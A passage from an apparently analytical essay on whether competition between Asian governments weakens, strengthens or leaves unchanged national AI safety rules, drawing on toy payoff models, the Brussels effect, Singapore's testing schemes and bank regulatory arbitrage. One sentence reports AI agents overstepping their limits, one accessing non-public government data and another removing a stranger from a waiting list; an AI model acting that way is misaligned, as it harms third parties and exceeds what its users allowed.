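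If only 1 unit of business moves, neither country gains by loosening its rules. A country that switches to light rules while its neighbour stays strict gets 5 + 1 − 2 = 4, which is worse than 5. If the neighbour already has light rules, staying strict brings 4 and switching brings 3. Switching benefits a country only when the business it attracts outweighs the harm, which here means more than 2 units of business.

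In the example so far, each country suffers all the harm from its own rules. But AI harm can cross borders, as when a criminal in one country uses a model from another. Suppose the 2 units of harm from each country's light rules fall equally on both countries. A country that switches to light rules then bears only 1 unit of the harm it causes, so it gains from switching if more than 1 unit of business moves. If 1.5 units move, both countries keep strict rules when the harm stays at home, and both adopt light rules when they split it.

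| Rules | 3 units move, harm stays at home | 1 unit moves, harm stays at home | 1.5 units move, harm split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strict | A 5, B 5 | A 5, B 5 | A 5, B 5 |
| A light, B strict | A 6, B 2 | A 4, B 4 | A 5.5, B 2.5 |
| A strict, B light | A 2, B 6 | A 4, B 4 | A 2.5, B 5.5 |
| Both light | A 3, B 3 | A 3, B 3 | A 3, B 3 |
| **Outcome** | Both light | Both strict | Both light |

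If the harm were spread evenly across five countries, a government would gain from setting lighter requirements whenever that attracted more than 0.4 units. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a similar effect among competing AI labs, each of which bears only part of the danger it adds by moving faster.

The numbers are only illustrative, and little published modelling exists to replace them. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), a game-theory paper on users, developers and regulators, lists competition between regulatory blocs among the topics researchers still need to model.

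The example also leaves out time, and real governments can respond to each other's cuts. If B matches A's cut after a year, A gains 1 unit in the first year and loses 2 in every year after that, so a government that looks even two years ahead has good reason not to start. A cut is more tempting if the neighbour doesn't notice it, because the gain lasts longer. Korea narrowed its AI Act partly through a ministry guideline on which systems count as high-impact, and a foreign government could easily miss a change like that.

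The example also fixes the total at 10 units. If light rules everywhere raised the total to 16, each country would get 8 − 2 = 6, and both would be better off than with strict rules. Many supporters of deregulation believe something like this. If they are right, governments may still race to lighten their rules, but both countries would benefit. The argument that competition is harmful therefore depends on light rules mostly moving AI business between countries without creating much more of it.

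### Who makes the argument

A month before Korea's AI Act took effect, an industry official warned in The Korea Times' *AI law set to be implemented next month amid biz concerns* (2025) that overly strict rules would give companies more reason to launch overseas than at home. Industry watchers told the paper that a growing number of Korean AI startups were considering Japan, partly because of its softer, voluntary approach. This is about as close as the Korean debate comes to the two-country example. But the people quoted had an interest in a lighter law, and the newspaper gave no count of companies that had left.

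The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reports that in April 2025 the Korean government responded to industry complaints by announcing that it might add exceptions to its power to investigate companies, amid concern that a single investigation could cripple a startup. That concern was about costs within Korea, and Japan had not yet passed its own AI law. In The Asia Business Daily's *Interview with Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party* (2026), Ahn, an opposition lawmaker, calls for revising the AI Basic Act at least once a year so that it does not stifle innovation.

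American companies warn more often that the United States will lose its lead than that they will leave. OpenAI has told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party is determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and Google has said that policy decisions will determine the outcome of a global competition. Competing for a technological lead works much like competing for business in the example, but a government that believes national security is at stake may accept far more harm to win.

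Abiri argues that such warnings themselves drive deregulation, and uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. That belief makes sense only if developing faster without regulation produces a lasting lead, if safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and if winning the race adds more security than careless deployment removes. Abiri rejects all three. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On that evidence, a government that drops its safety rules gains a lead of months and takes on risks that may be permanent.

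Abiri is least convincing on recursive improvement, where AI speeds up the research that produces its successors. A lead of a few months could then grow instead of disappearing. Abiri replies mainly with the history of nuclear, chemical and biological technology, none of which could improve itself. Still, a government could accept the argument for a lasting lead and doubt that safety testing would make it lose that lead.

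Abiri sees a milder version of the same thinking in China. The government dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its 2023 draft rules on generative AI, while keeping security assessments and strict content rules. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's leniency may give its companies a short-term advantage over European and American ones. If so, competition weakened a Chinese rule, but the competitors that mattered were outside Asia. This is uncertain because Chinese officials deliberate in private, so scholars have to infer their motives from speeches and successive drafts.

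A false warning that companies will leave can start a race to lower requirements. Suppose only 1 unit of business would move between A and B if their rules differed, but both governments believe companies that say it would be 3. Both adopt light rules and end up with 3 units each. No business moves because their rules still match, so each government can easily conclude that its cut kept developers from leaving. Either government would get 4 units instead of 3 if it alone returned to strict rules, but neither is likely to find this out because trying it looks too risky.

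Companies have an interest in overstating how much business would move, and Lancieri and colleagues expect them to act strategically, sometimes by trying to shape the rules in their favor. Companies can also mislead governments about how strict a rival country is. US industry representatives have claimed that Chinese developers face no constraints, although China has more binding AI rules than any of the other four Asian countries.

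### Light rules as an attraction

Japan is the clearest example of an Asian country advertising itself to AI companies. In *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), the government repeats its aim of making Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". It wants the country to be a hub for AI innovation, with more data centres, tax incentives for investment, and better pay and living conditions for top researchers from abroad. It admits that the gap in private investment and AI use between Japan and other growing countries had widened by 2025. It also promises a fundamental review of laws and guidelines that affect AI.

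Japan's idea of being "AI-friendly" includes reliability as well as light regulation, though. The government treats "Trustworthy AI" as Japan's competitive edge and plans to build platforms for testing how reliable models are. The official outline of Japan's AI Act, published by Japanese Law Translation, lists international competitiveness and transparency as basic principles. Japan seems to be selling both few legal penalties and a reputation for reliability, and it is hard to say how much each adds to its appeal. Japan's governing party was already using a version of the slogan in 2023, before Korea's law, so Japan did not adopt it to undercut the Korean Act.

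Japan has gone further in privacy law. In July 2026, parliament loosened the restrictions on using personal data to develop AI (Jiji Press, *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development*, 2026). Companies will be able to share personal data without the person's consent if the recipient uses it only for AI development or similar statistical work, and the law adds penalties for breaking these conditions. Privacy rules are not safety requirements, but Japan relaxed these binding rules expressly to help AI developers, which it can't do with safety duties that it never made binding.

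A speaker at Asia Tech x Singapore, a technology conference, said small jurisdictions like Singapore are wary of overregulating and driving innovation elsewhere. The speaker linked this to the Collingridge dilemma, in which a new technology is easy to regulate early, when its problems are unclear, and hard to regulate once they are clear. Fear of losing business is another reason to wait. *A Difficult Act to Maintain*, a critical article in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that Singapore's "light touch" is a political and economic settlement that strengthens the country's place in the global digital economy.

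### Do safety rules decide where developers go?

The weakest premise is that safety rules, rather than computing power, talent, customers or geopolitics, decide where developers go. Some warnings that developers will leave are about other causes. Anthropic told the US government that American developers might have to move overseas because of energy supply. In a British survey that Abiri cites, 43% of technology founders were considering moving their headquarters abroad, and the survey's publisher pointed to shortages of talent and of capital for growing companies.

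Korean startups care about regulation, but the AI Basic Act is not their main complaint. In September 2025, Startup Alliance, a Korean startup support organisation, surveyed 101 AI startups. KoreaTechDesk reports that 48.5% named the privacy law as the greatest barrier to AI growth and 22.8% named the AI Basic Act. The Act had not yet taken effect, so the survey may understate its burden. Still, if Japan draws Korean startups away with lighter rules, its new privacy law could well matter more than its lack of AI safety duties. Among government AI policies, startups were most hopeful about computing infrastructure, followed by regulatory reform, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Startup Alliance Publishes Report on "AI Policy Directions Expected by Startups"*.

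A company that seems to be moving to avoid strict rules may be moving for its customers. Allganize, an AI company, moved its headquarters from Houston to Tokyo in 2022, before Korea or Japan had an AI law. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Providing Services to Toyota and Nippon Steel*, the company made about half its sales in Japan and planned to list its shares there. Government support can also make up for a stricter law. The International Trade Administration tells American companies that Korea remains attractive because its government combines regulation with industrial support and a transition period.

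None of this rules out a race. In the two-country example, a government has reason to loosen its safety rules if the business it would attract outweighs the share of the harm it expects to bear itself, even if those rules are not the main reason companies move. For a startup choosing between Seoul and Tokyo, with customers in both, a lighter law might well decide the choice. It is much less likely to decide where a company builds a large data centre, which needs chips, land and years of reliable electricity. Banks can move loans across borders far more easily than companies can move data centres, so even strong evidence that banks seek out lighter rules would probably overstate how readily the largest AI developers would do the same.

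## The case that competition raises requirements

A government can also compete by being strict. Companies that export to a strict market may want the same rules at home. Customers who worry about AI may prefer to buy from a country they trust. And a government whose rules other countries copy gives its own companies a head start. Any of these could raise requirements without a treaty, but only under conditions that AI partly meets.

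### Exporting to a strict market

California set strict emission standards for cars, and carmakers that wanted to sell there had to build cleaner ones. Other American states later tightened their own standards to match. The political scientist David Vogel described this "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). According to *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, the introduction to a volume of essays that grew out of Vogel's book, virtually all scholars who have examined the claim that globalisation causes a race to the bottom dispute it, though the public tends to assume it is true.

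A company changes its product to get into a market with strict rules. It may then find one version cheaper to make than two, and sell the strict version everywhere. The strict rule would then cost the company almost nothing extra at home but would raise costs for rivals that never exported, so the company has a reason to lobby for it. Of these steps, only the lobbying changes what any government requires.

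Some evidence from other fields fits this account. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* found a pattern consistent with it among developing countries that export cars and car parts to countries with stricter emission standards. In an article on collective labour rights, Greenhill reports that whom a country trades with matters, rather than how much it trades. If AI works the same way, a Korean developer whose customers are mostly European is more likely to support strict Korean rules than one that sells only in Seoul and Tokyo.

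The legal scholar Anu Bradford extended the idea to the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), which argues that the EU exports its rules without other countries' cooperation. In a 2021 interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford lists five conditions for a country to do this: a large and fairly uniform consumer market, officials able to write and enforce detailed rules, the political will to make them strict, a regulatory target that cannot move away, and a product that companies would rather not make in several versions.

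None of the five Asian countries clearly meets all of the first three conditions. China comes closest, since it has the market, the officials and the strict rules. But Bradford doubted in 2021 that a "Beijing effect" would come soon, because Chinese consumers were not yet rich enough to demand the protection that Europeans do. India, Japan and Singapore bind developers too little, and Korea's market is much smaller.

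The fourth condition holds for rules on services, because local users stay where they are, but not for rules on training, because developers can move training elsewhere. Bradford uses the same distinction to explain why American influence has been weaker than Europe's. The United States concentrated on finance, where capital can leave, while the EU concentrated on consumer markets. Upward pressure may therefore be weaker in banking, so evidence from banks could understate how far rules on consumer AI would rise.

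The last condition is the most doubtful for AI. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, ask how early in development a company has to split its product to meet a strict market's rules. If a rule requires different training data, the company may have to train a second model, which is expensive and gives it good reason to sell the compliant model everywhere. If the company can comply by changing the interface or switching off a feature, keeping two versions costs little. Tesla, for example, reduced Autopilot's functions in Europe through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

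A company will also weigh how many users it has outside the strict market. Suppose keeping two versions of a chatbot costs $5 million a year, and extending the strict version to other countries costs $0.10 per user for human review. With 20 million users elsewhere, the extra review costs $2 million, so the company offers only the strict version. With 100 million, it costs $10 million, so the company keeps both versions. Rules that developers satisfy once, such as a risk assessment of the model, should therefore spread further than rules that require more staff for each additional user.

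Developers can comply with many of Asia's binding rules country by country. A developer can label content for users in India and leave the label off in Japan. Siegmann and Anderljung, however, see a modest chance that companies will keep labels everywhere because removing them would look dishonest. Developers can also filter different answers in different countries, or stay out of a country. Governments can also block individual products, as Indonesia and Malaysia did with the chatbot Grok.

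China's rules are the strictest of the five, but they probably have little effect on the products sold in other countries. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that many global companies already offer separate versions for China. Chinese developers could apply their home rules to their exports, but China's generative AI measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't require developers to keep the same safeguards for customers in Jakarta.

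Tests of what a model can do are a partial exception. If one country required developers to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, the result would apply to the same model in every other country, and the developer would save nothing by ignoring it elsewhere. But the company could still release the model in countries that set no limit. Market access could therefore spread knowledge of a danger much more easily than a duty to act on it.

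### Selling trust

A hospital that buys an AI system usually can't tell whether the system is safe. If it trusts a tester, it may pay more for a system that passed, and developers who expect to pass will seek out the test. Bradford describes companies doing something similar when they list their shares on an exchange with stricter reporting rules. For a country to profit from certifying AI systems, customers have to care about safety, the certificate has to be hard to get for unsafe systems, and rival countries must be unable to offer an equally good one.

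Singapore's government makes this case about itself. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026), the digital minister, told AI safety researchers in May that some countries compete on market size and others on computing power or capital, and that Singapore, which cannot outspend them, will compete on trust. She called safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition" and said that a company choosing where to build a research centre should consider whether the surrounding AI industry is trusted and well governed.

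That is a claim about what companies should weigh, and the speech included no example of a company that had done so. Two days later, Teo (2026), in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026*, admitted that Singapore's home market might not attract much attention by itself. Teo said the country attracts companies through its global network and its record of trusted technology adoption, and cited Nvidia's new research lab, which studies robotics and efficient AI. Nvidia may well value a predictable government, but AI testing rules seem unlikely to be the reason it came.

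The government has built this offer step by step. At Davos in 2022 it launched AI Verify as "the world's first" framework and toolkit for testing AI governance. The Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022) lists ten companies that had tried it or commented on it, including Google, Microsoft and the bank DBS. In 2026 the government's AI Verify Foundation began accrediting firms that test AI applications for other companies, and in October it named the first five, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

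The accreditation scheme is also industrial policy. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* asks applicants to commit to doing business in Singapore and offers them introductions to customers. The Economic Development Board, which courts foreign investors, publicises the scheme in *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), which quotes the foundation calling the shortage of qualified testers an opportunity for Singapore to help set the standard. Other governments can see the same opportunity. Britain published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) eight months before Singapore announced its scheme.

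These measures may have reasons other than competition. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes October's test kit for agents as one of several tools meant to establish Singapore's global reputation as an AI safety testbed. But the kit also followed a series of accidents. An experimental OpenAI agent had accessed non-public information in an Australian government system, and another agent, asked to book a gym class, had removed a stranger from the waiting list. Singapore might have published the same kit even if it had no interest in its reputation.

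The two-country example has a different result if strict rules attract business. Suppose a strict country draws 1 unit from a neighbour with light rules. When both are strict, each still gets 5. A government that loosens its rules alone loses 1 in business and 2 in harm from accidents, leaving it with 2, while one that tightens alone goes from 3 to 6. Both therefore choose strict rules, and would even if they ignored the harm from accidents, because light rules now lose business. But the 1 unit has to be the net effect of customers who come for safety and developers who leave to avoid the cost, and nobody has measured either for AI in Asia.

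### Writing the rules that others copy

Korean officials have promoted the AI Basic Act as one of the world's first comprehensive AI laws. China's government proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and a world AI cooperation organisation in 2025. Part of the appeal of leading on AI rules is prestige. It could also help domestic companies, because if other countries copy a rule, companies in the country that wrote it have already adapted and their foreign competitors have to catch up.

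The economists Porter and van der Linde made this argument about environmental rules. As the clean transport research group ICCT (2017) summarises it, countries that adopt strict standards early give their industries an advantage if the world market is moving in the same direction. The advantage depends heavily on that condition. For example, Korea's computing threshold for very large models is ten times the EU's, so a Korean developer whose model fell between the two would get no practice at home in meeting the EU's rules.

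Competing to regulate first does not necessarily produce strict rules. Governments may prefer to copy a rule that costs little, and a government that wants to be early can pass a law before deciding how much it should demand. Lawyers at the Korean firm Lee & Ko told Nikkei Asia in 2024 that Korea's bill followed the principle of adopting technology first and regulating later (*From China to Singapore, Asia's AI policy "gaps" pose headaches for business*). Even after the ministry narrowed the Act, the wish to be early may have given Korea modest requirements where it had none. China's two proposals address other governments and add no duties for developers.

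Rivalry over technical standards might do more to raise requirements. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a proposed international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking generative AI and for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The standard builds on Singapore's toolkits and is meant to make results reproducible and comparable. Radaelli's point that firms can shop for lighter rules only if they can compare them also applies to customers. A cautious buyer has little reason to prefer a system from the stricter country until test reports from both countries measure the same thing.

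### Commitment or advertisement

One objection is that a country can gain a reputation for safety with frameworks that demand very little. Much of the evidence comes from Singapore's own documents. According to the 2022 launch statement, AI Verify neither defines ethical standards nor guarantees that a system is safe. The *AI Verify Primer* (2023) states that there is "no pass or fail" and that the version available at the time could not test generative AI.

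Later schemes are only slightly more demanding. In July 2026 Singapore's government published guidelines for a chatbot "info card" that explains a product's limits and safeguards in plain language. According to Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026), Google, Meta and others said they intended to use the guidelines as a reference over the next 12 months. That is a much weaker commitment than promising to follow them. Accreditation applies to the tester, and the company that buys the test can still ignore the result. Aw (2025), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, noted that an earlier pilot tested applications but not the foundation models underneath them, where many of the gravest risks lie.

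| Singapore scheme | Who takes part | Can they fail? | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Verify | Companies that test their own systems | No | No |
| Tester accreditation | Firms that test other companies' AI | Yes | No |
| Chatbot info card | Chatbot providers | No | No |
| Cybersecurity label for home routers | Router makers | Yes | Yes |

The router label is the best answer to the objection. *RT AI Toolkit* (2026), from the regional law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, reports that Singapore will raise its compulsory security level for home routers from 1 to 2 by 2027. So the government binds companies once it has a test it trusts. When a member of parliament asked in February 2026 whether it would require content filters and watermarks for high-risk AI tools, the digital ministry replied that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing (MDDI, 2026). That is a fair reason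 to wait, since a compulsory test that measures the wrong thing could do more harm than a voluntary one, but it will always apply if AI keeps changing faster than the tests. In October, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) suggested that the government was at least considering doing more.

A commitment differs from an advertisement in that the government gives something up to keep it. The most convincing sign would be a regulator delaying or refusing a product from a company it badly wanted to attract, as Chinese officials did when they held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot. Singapore's officials cannot do this under its AI schemes, because participation is voluntary. A smaller sign would be a tester losing its accreditation. Accreditation lasts 12 months, so the first renewals should fall due in autumn 2027. If the foundation never turned anyone down, customers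 would learn very little from its approval.

Outsiders' behaviour would also be informative, because a foreign regulator that accepted a Singaporean test report in place of its own, or an insurer that charged less for a system with one, would be taking a risk on the quality of the test. Praise at conferences and companies' promises to use a guideline as a reference involve no such risk.

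## The case that national rules stay apart whatever competitors do

In 2021 Japan's economy ministry concluded that the country did not need general binding rules for AI. None of the other four countries had binding AI rules in force for Japan to undercut, and Korea did not pass its AI law until the end of 2024. This timing supports a third answer, that governments regulate AI the way they already regulate other things and that competition for developers makes little difference to what they require.

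Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction: The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, study why governments adopt policies that others have adopted. They treat independent choice as the null hypothesis, so researchers should assume that each government decided alone until they can show that conditions at home don't explain what it did. This favors the view that national rules stay apart, because it puts the burden of proof on anyone who says competition changed a rule, but it is not evidence that governments ignore each other.

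### Domestic causes

The 2025 comparison *Navigating AI Policy Landscapes* links China's AI rules to the government's emphasis on surveillance, social stability and control. The country's main safety assessment is consistent with this, since a chatbot needs one if it could influence public opinion. A government that cared only about attracting developers would have little reason to single out those services.

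Korea and Japan differ mainly in who makes the rules. In the 2025 chapter *AI Governance in East Asia*, Lin finds that Korea prefers laws passed by the legislature to initiatives by individual agencies. Its 2020 law on "intelligent informatization" replaced a 2009 statute, which had grown out of a law to promote the information technology industry. The AI Basic Act, which combines subsidies and duties, looks like the next law in that series.

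Japan has instead worked through consultation. Since 2016 its communications ministry has brought companies, academics and civil society together in a standing conference on AI. The conference's reports have no legal force but have shaped later policy. IGCC, a University of California research institute, describes the AI Promotion Act as part of a "distinctive governance tradition" in which ministries supply the detail through guidance.

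That guidance may put more pressure on companies than it appears to. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compared countries that have no developer of the most advanced models, which leaves out China. Its Japanese interviewee said that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", and that the pressure comes through bidding and procurement. This is one person's account, but if it is right, a startup that moved from Seoul to Tokyo to escape regulation might escape less of it than it expected.

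Singapore's agencies can act quickly because they don't wait for a statute. Lin says they take principles from international bodies and turn them into practical guidance for companies. India prioritizes development, and *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes the country's rapid growth in AI capability and its investment in digital public infrastructure. India's guidelines deliberately keep the proposed AI incident database free of penalties so that companies will report to it. Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that treated a missing penalty as a design choice.

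The domestic explanation is weakest for Singapore and India. A government that wants economic growth usually wants foreign investment too, so policies attributed to "development" may be responses to competition. It is also easy to find a national tradition that explains a policy after the fact. Japan's privacy law is binding and carries penalties, so if Japan had passed a strict AI law in 2025, observers could have pointed to the privacy law as its model.

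### The cost of changing course

Path dependence means that an early choice becomes harder to reverse over time. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, illustrates it with an urn that holds one black ball and one red ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. A red first draw raises the share of red balls from 50% to 67%, but a red draw when the urn already holds 50 balls of each colour raises it only to 50.5%. Luck in the first few draws therefore has a large effect on the final mixture.

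Pierson takes four causes of this pattern from the economics of technology. A system is expensive to set up, people get better at using it, it becomes more useful as others adopt it, and people back whatever they expect to last. At least the first two apply to China's safety assessment. Officials have built a filing process, companies have built question banks, and approvals that once took months later took weeks. Abolishing the assessment would waste much of that work. Japan, by contrast, would need inspectors, an appeals procedure and judges who understood the new duties if it wanted to bind developers.

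Existing agencies add to the inertia. Schwab and colleagues counted 144 public bodies with a role in governing general-purpose AI, 113 of which existed before they took on that role. These bodies mostly regulate the companies they already dealt with, using powers they already had. Countries with very different legal systems share this reliance on existing bodies. The researchers say it fits the large number of rules that target single sectors or the use of AI rather than the building of models, but they present this as a hypothesis to test. They judge that countries have taken different routes because their institutions started from different places, not because the countries disagree about what matters.

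In the earlier two-country example, where 3 units of business moved and the harm stayed at home, a country that loosened its rules alone gained 1 unit a year. If retraining officials, rewriting guidance and settling legal disputes cost 2 units in the first year, the country would lose 1 unit that year, and its neighbour might respond before it could recover the money. If 5 units of business moved instead, the country would gain 3 units a year and recover the cost of the change in the first year. Path dependence can therefore keep rules in place when competition is weak, whether the pressure is to loosen or to tighten, but strong competition could still overcome it.

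Inertia also does more to keep a country's rules in place than to keep them strict. Korea kept its statute but narrowed it through a decree and a guideline, which was far easier than repealing it. A government that wanted to undercut its neighbours could do the same. New rules are also easy to drop, as India showed in March 2024 when it withdrew its permission requirement after two weeks. Most AI rules in the region are only a few years old, so inertia probably comes more from the agencies behind them than from the rules themselves.

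Pierson expects path dependence to be especially strong in politics, partly because competition and learning correct mistakes less reliably there than in markets. Anyone who thinks countries compete hard for AI developers would dispute the claim about competition. The theory explains how differences between national rules could last, but it isn't evidence that competition between countries is weak.

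### Governments that cite each other

Asian governments do read each other's AI policies. These are the references Lin lists:

| Document | Asian governments it draws on | Others it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| China's white paper on AI (2022) | Japan | EU, US, G7, G20, OECD |
| Japan's policy paper on AI governance (2021) | Singapore | EU, US, the standards bodies ISO and IEEE |
| Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework | None listed | EU, OECD, IEEE |
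| Taiwan's research guidelines (2019) and first AI bill | China, Japan | EU, US, UK, France, OECD, IEEE |

Every government in the table drew more on outside sources than on its neighbours, and Lin judges that cross-referencing within Asia has grown but is not yet fully developed. Lin finds that practices still diverge even though governments read the same documents, and attributes this to established legal habits, institutions and relations between government and business, which make it hard to change approach.

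However, the chapter only partly supports the idea that competitors don't matter. Lin thinks that China, Japan, Korea and Taiwan need to follow each other's rules because they compete in the same technology supply chains, and that common standards help their exporters. On this account, competition gives governments a reason to align their rules, though they haven't yet done so.

### Learning without competing

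A regulator may copy a neighbour's rule because it seems to work, even if no company would move because of that rule. Simmons and colleagues distinguish this kind of learning, which changes only what officials believe a rule will do, from competition, in which the neighbour's choice changes what a government gains or loses from its own rule.

Suppose officials in one country think there is a 50% chance that labels on AI-generated video reduce fraud. If labels work, fraud will fall in a country that adopts them 80% of the time. If they don't, it will fall anyway 40% of the time. When a neighbour adopts labels and its fraud falls, the officials should raise their estimate to 67%:

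(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67

If the same thing happens in another country, they should raise it to 80%. They might then require labels even though no business was at stake. They could still be wrong, because governments often look only at a few prominent successes and can copy each other into a bad policy.

Governments that learn from each other should copy rules that have visibly worked, whoever wrote them, while governments that compete should respond to rivals for the same investors whether or not the rivals' rules worked. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* separates these two effects in American cities' smoking rules between 1975 and 2000, and finds that larger cities were better at learning from others and less afraid of losing business to their neighbours. If countries behave similarly, Singapore should be more sensitive to its competitors than China or India are.

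Neither competition nor learning explains Asia's labelling rules well. The rules apply to services for local users, which companies can't easily move, so competition is an unlikely cause. China's detailed labelling rules had been in force for only about five months when India adopted its own, which left India little time to find out whether they worked. Governments may have been responding to the same deepfakes at the same time. They may also have been imitating each other, adopting a policy because their peers valued it or because it looked like the proper response. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016) distinguish imitation from learning.

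Learning from other countries can also weaken rules. Officials in Tokyo who watched Korean startups struggle with the AI Basic Act might decide against binding rules because they think such rules do more harm than good. They would make the same decision if they hoped to attract those startups, so only their reasons would show whether they were learning or competing.

### What Korea and Taiwan have enacted

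Lin's chapter in *Inter-Asian Law* (Erie and Lin, 2025) described Korea and Taiwan as preferring statutes but waiting for the right time to pass them. When Lin wrote it, Korea's bill was still pending, and Taiwan's cabinet had postponed its own in 2023, partly to align it with rules elsewhere. Korea's legislature passed its AI Basic Act a year before the chapter appeared online on 16 December 2025, and Taiwan's passed an act of the same name a week after it appeared. Both acts took effect in January 2026.

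Korea's Act binds companies, but JD Supra's *AI Watch* reports that Taiwan's imposes no obligations on the private sector. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act* presents the Act's principles as ones the government must follow when it promotes AI. Taiwan's Act has only 20 clauses, according to Stanford FSI's *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia*.

The preference for statutes correctly predicted that both Taiwan and South Korea would legislate, but it gave little indication of how much their laws would require. That is a serious weakness when the question is whether safety requirements rise or fall. The timing of the laws also counts against the view that governments act alone. Taiwan had delayed partly to see what others did, and Seoul hoped its law would strengthen its claim to regional leadership, according to Mulrenan (2026), in *South Korea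 hopes to become AI leader*. Still, if the two governments were competing to pass the first comprehensive law, that competition did not lead them to pass the same one.

### Shared words, separate duties

National rules may come to use similar wording while still imposing different duties. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) calls the seven principles in Taiwan's Act "internationally prevalent". They include privacy, transparency, fairness and accountability. The voluntary guidance in Japan and Singapore covers mostly the same principles.

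The pattern extends well beyond Asia. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) coded 74 national strategies that were available in English. They found that 68 endorsed ethical use of AI, while fewer than 30 focused on legislation and regulation, which they call "divergence-within-convergence". Strategies announce intentions, not what governments later enacted, but Schwab and colleagues found something similar in the rules themselves. Sixteen of their 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of four areas (assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses and reporting incidents), but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law.

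A checklist can make countries look more alike than they are. India, Korea and Singapore all have something in each of the four areas. But Korea's law sets a computing threshold and attaches duties to it, while Singapore's framework for generative AI recommends reporting incidents above a severity threshold that it doesn't define. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the Asia-Pacific countries are not converging on a shared model, and that Korea is as far from Japan and Singapore as either is from the EU.

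A government that borrows a principle from another country saves drafting time and gains some legitimacy without requiring any company to change its product. Such principles can later become binding, as they did in Korea, which published ethical guidelines in 2020 and a binding law four years later. Governments may also converge on lighter duties. Melbourne Asia Review's *How governments in Asia juggle the pros and cons of AI* describes Japan's recent turn to a "light touch" as part of a wider Asian shift towards oversight that favours innovation. But the economy ministry's 2021 conclusion suggests that Japan already preferred light regulation before that shift.

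### Where the three answers part

The cases for falling, rising and separate requirements disagree on five points:

- **Whether firms move:** a race to the bottom needs developers who would leave for lighter rules, a race to the top needs customers or investors who prefer strict ones, and lasting differences are likelier if other things decide where developers go.
- **Whether regulators follow them:** people who expect a race think governments change their rules to win or keep business, while people who expect lasting differences think governments mostly leave them alone.
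- **Whether officials and companies apply the written rules:** strict laws that nobody enforces could hide a race to the bottom, and voluntary guidance that companies treat as compulsory could hide convergence.
- **Whose decisions regulators respond to:** a race between Asian countries requires them to react to each other, and they may instead be reacting to Brussels, Washington or pressure at home.
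- **Whether a shared minimum exists:** an agreed floor like the Basel minimum would limit how far competition could lower requirements, and could raise the weakest ones without any race to the top.

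## Whether banks moved to countries with lighter rules

Banks have moved lending, subsidiaries and takeovers towards countries with lighter rules. The evidence for this is fairly clear and comes from several kinds of data, though the effects were mostly modest. Little activity seems to have escaped rules that applied to every lender in a market. Researchers still disagree about whether the movement did any harm.

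### How much lending moved

Most later work starts from a study by Houston and colleagues of lending from 26 countries to 120 others between 1996 and 2007. They measured the yearly growth in the claims (loans, securities and other assets) that one country's banks held on borrowers in another. They took the strictness of each country's rules from three World Bank surveys of bank regulators, from around 1999, 2002 and 2005. One score, for restrictions on activities, rates how tightly a country limits banks' entry into securities, insurance and real estate, from 1 (no limits) to 4 (prohibition) for each.

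They then fitted a gravity model, which economists normally use to explain trade. The basic model predicts that two countries trade more if their economies are large and less if they are far apart. The banking version predicts growth in lending from one country to another based on the rules in each country, the distance between them, whether they share a language, and their incomes, populations and legal institutions. It also includes a constant for each country, to account for anything about that country that never changes, and one for each year, to account for worldwide booms and slumps. The estimate of arbitrage is the link between rules and lending that remains after controlling for these other factors.

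Foreign bank lending to the borrowing country with the fewest activity restrictions grew about 2.25 percentage points a year faster than lending to the country with the most. Average growth was 2.89%. Suppose both countries start with $100 of foreign bank lending and differ only in these restrictions. If lending to the strictest country grows at the average rate, it reaches about $134 after ten years, while lending to the most lenient reaches about $167.

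That is a large gap, but it is between countries at opposite ends of the scale. The score runs from 3 to 12, so if the two countries were near the ends, each one-step difference in score corresponded to only about a quarter of a point a year. A government that loosened its rules slightly would have had trouble noticing the effect.

Other kinds of rules had similar effects. The table shows how lending growth changed, in percentage points a year, when a country's rules were one standard deviation stricter.

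| Stricter rule | Lending out of the strict country | Lending into the strict country |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | +1.05 | −0.77 |
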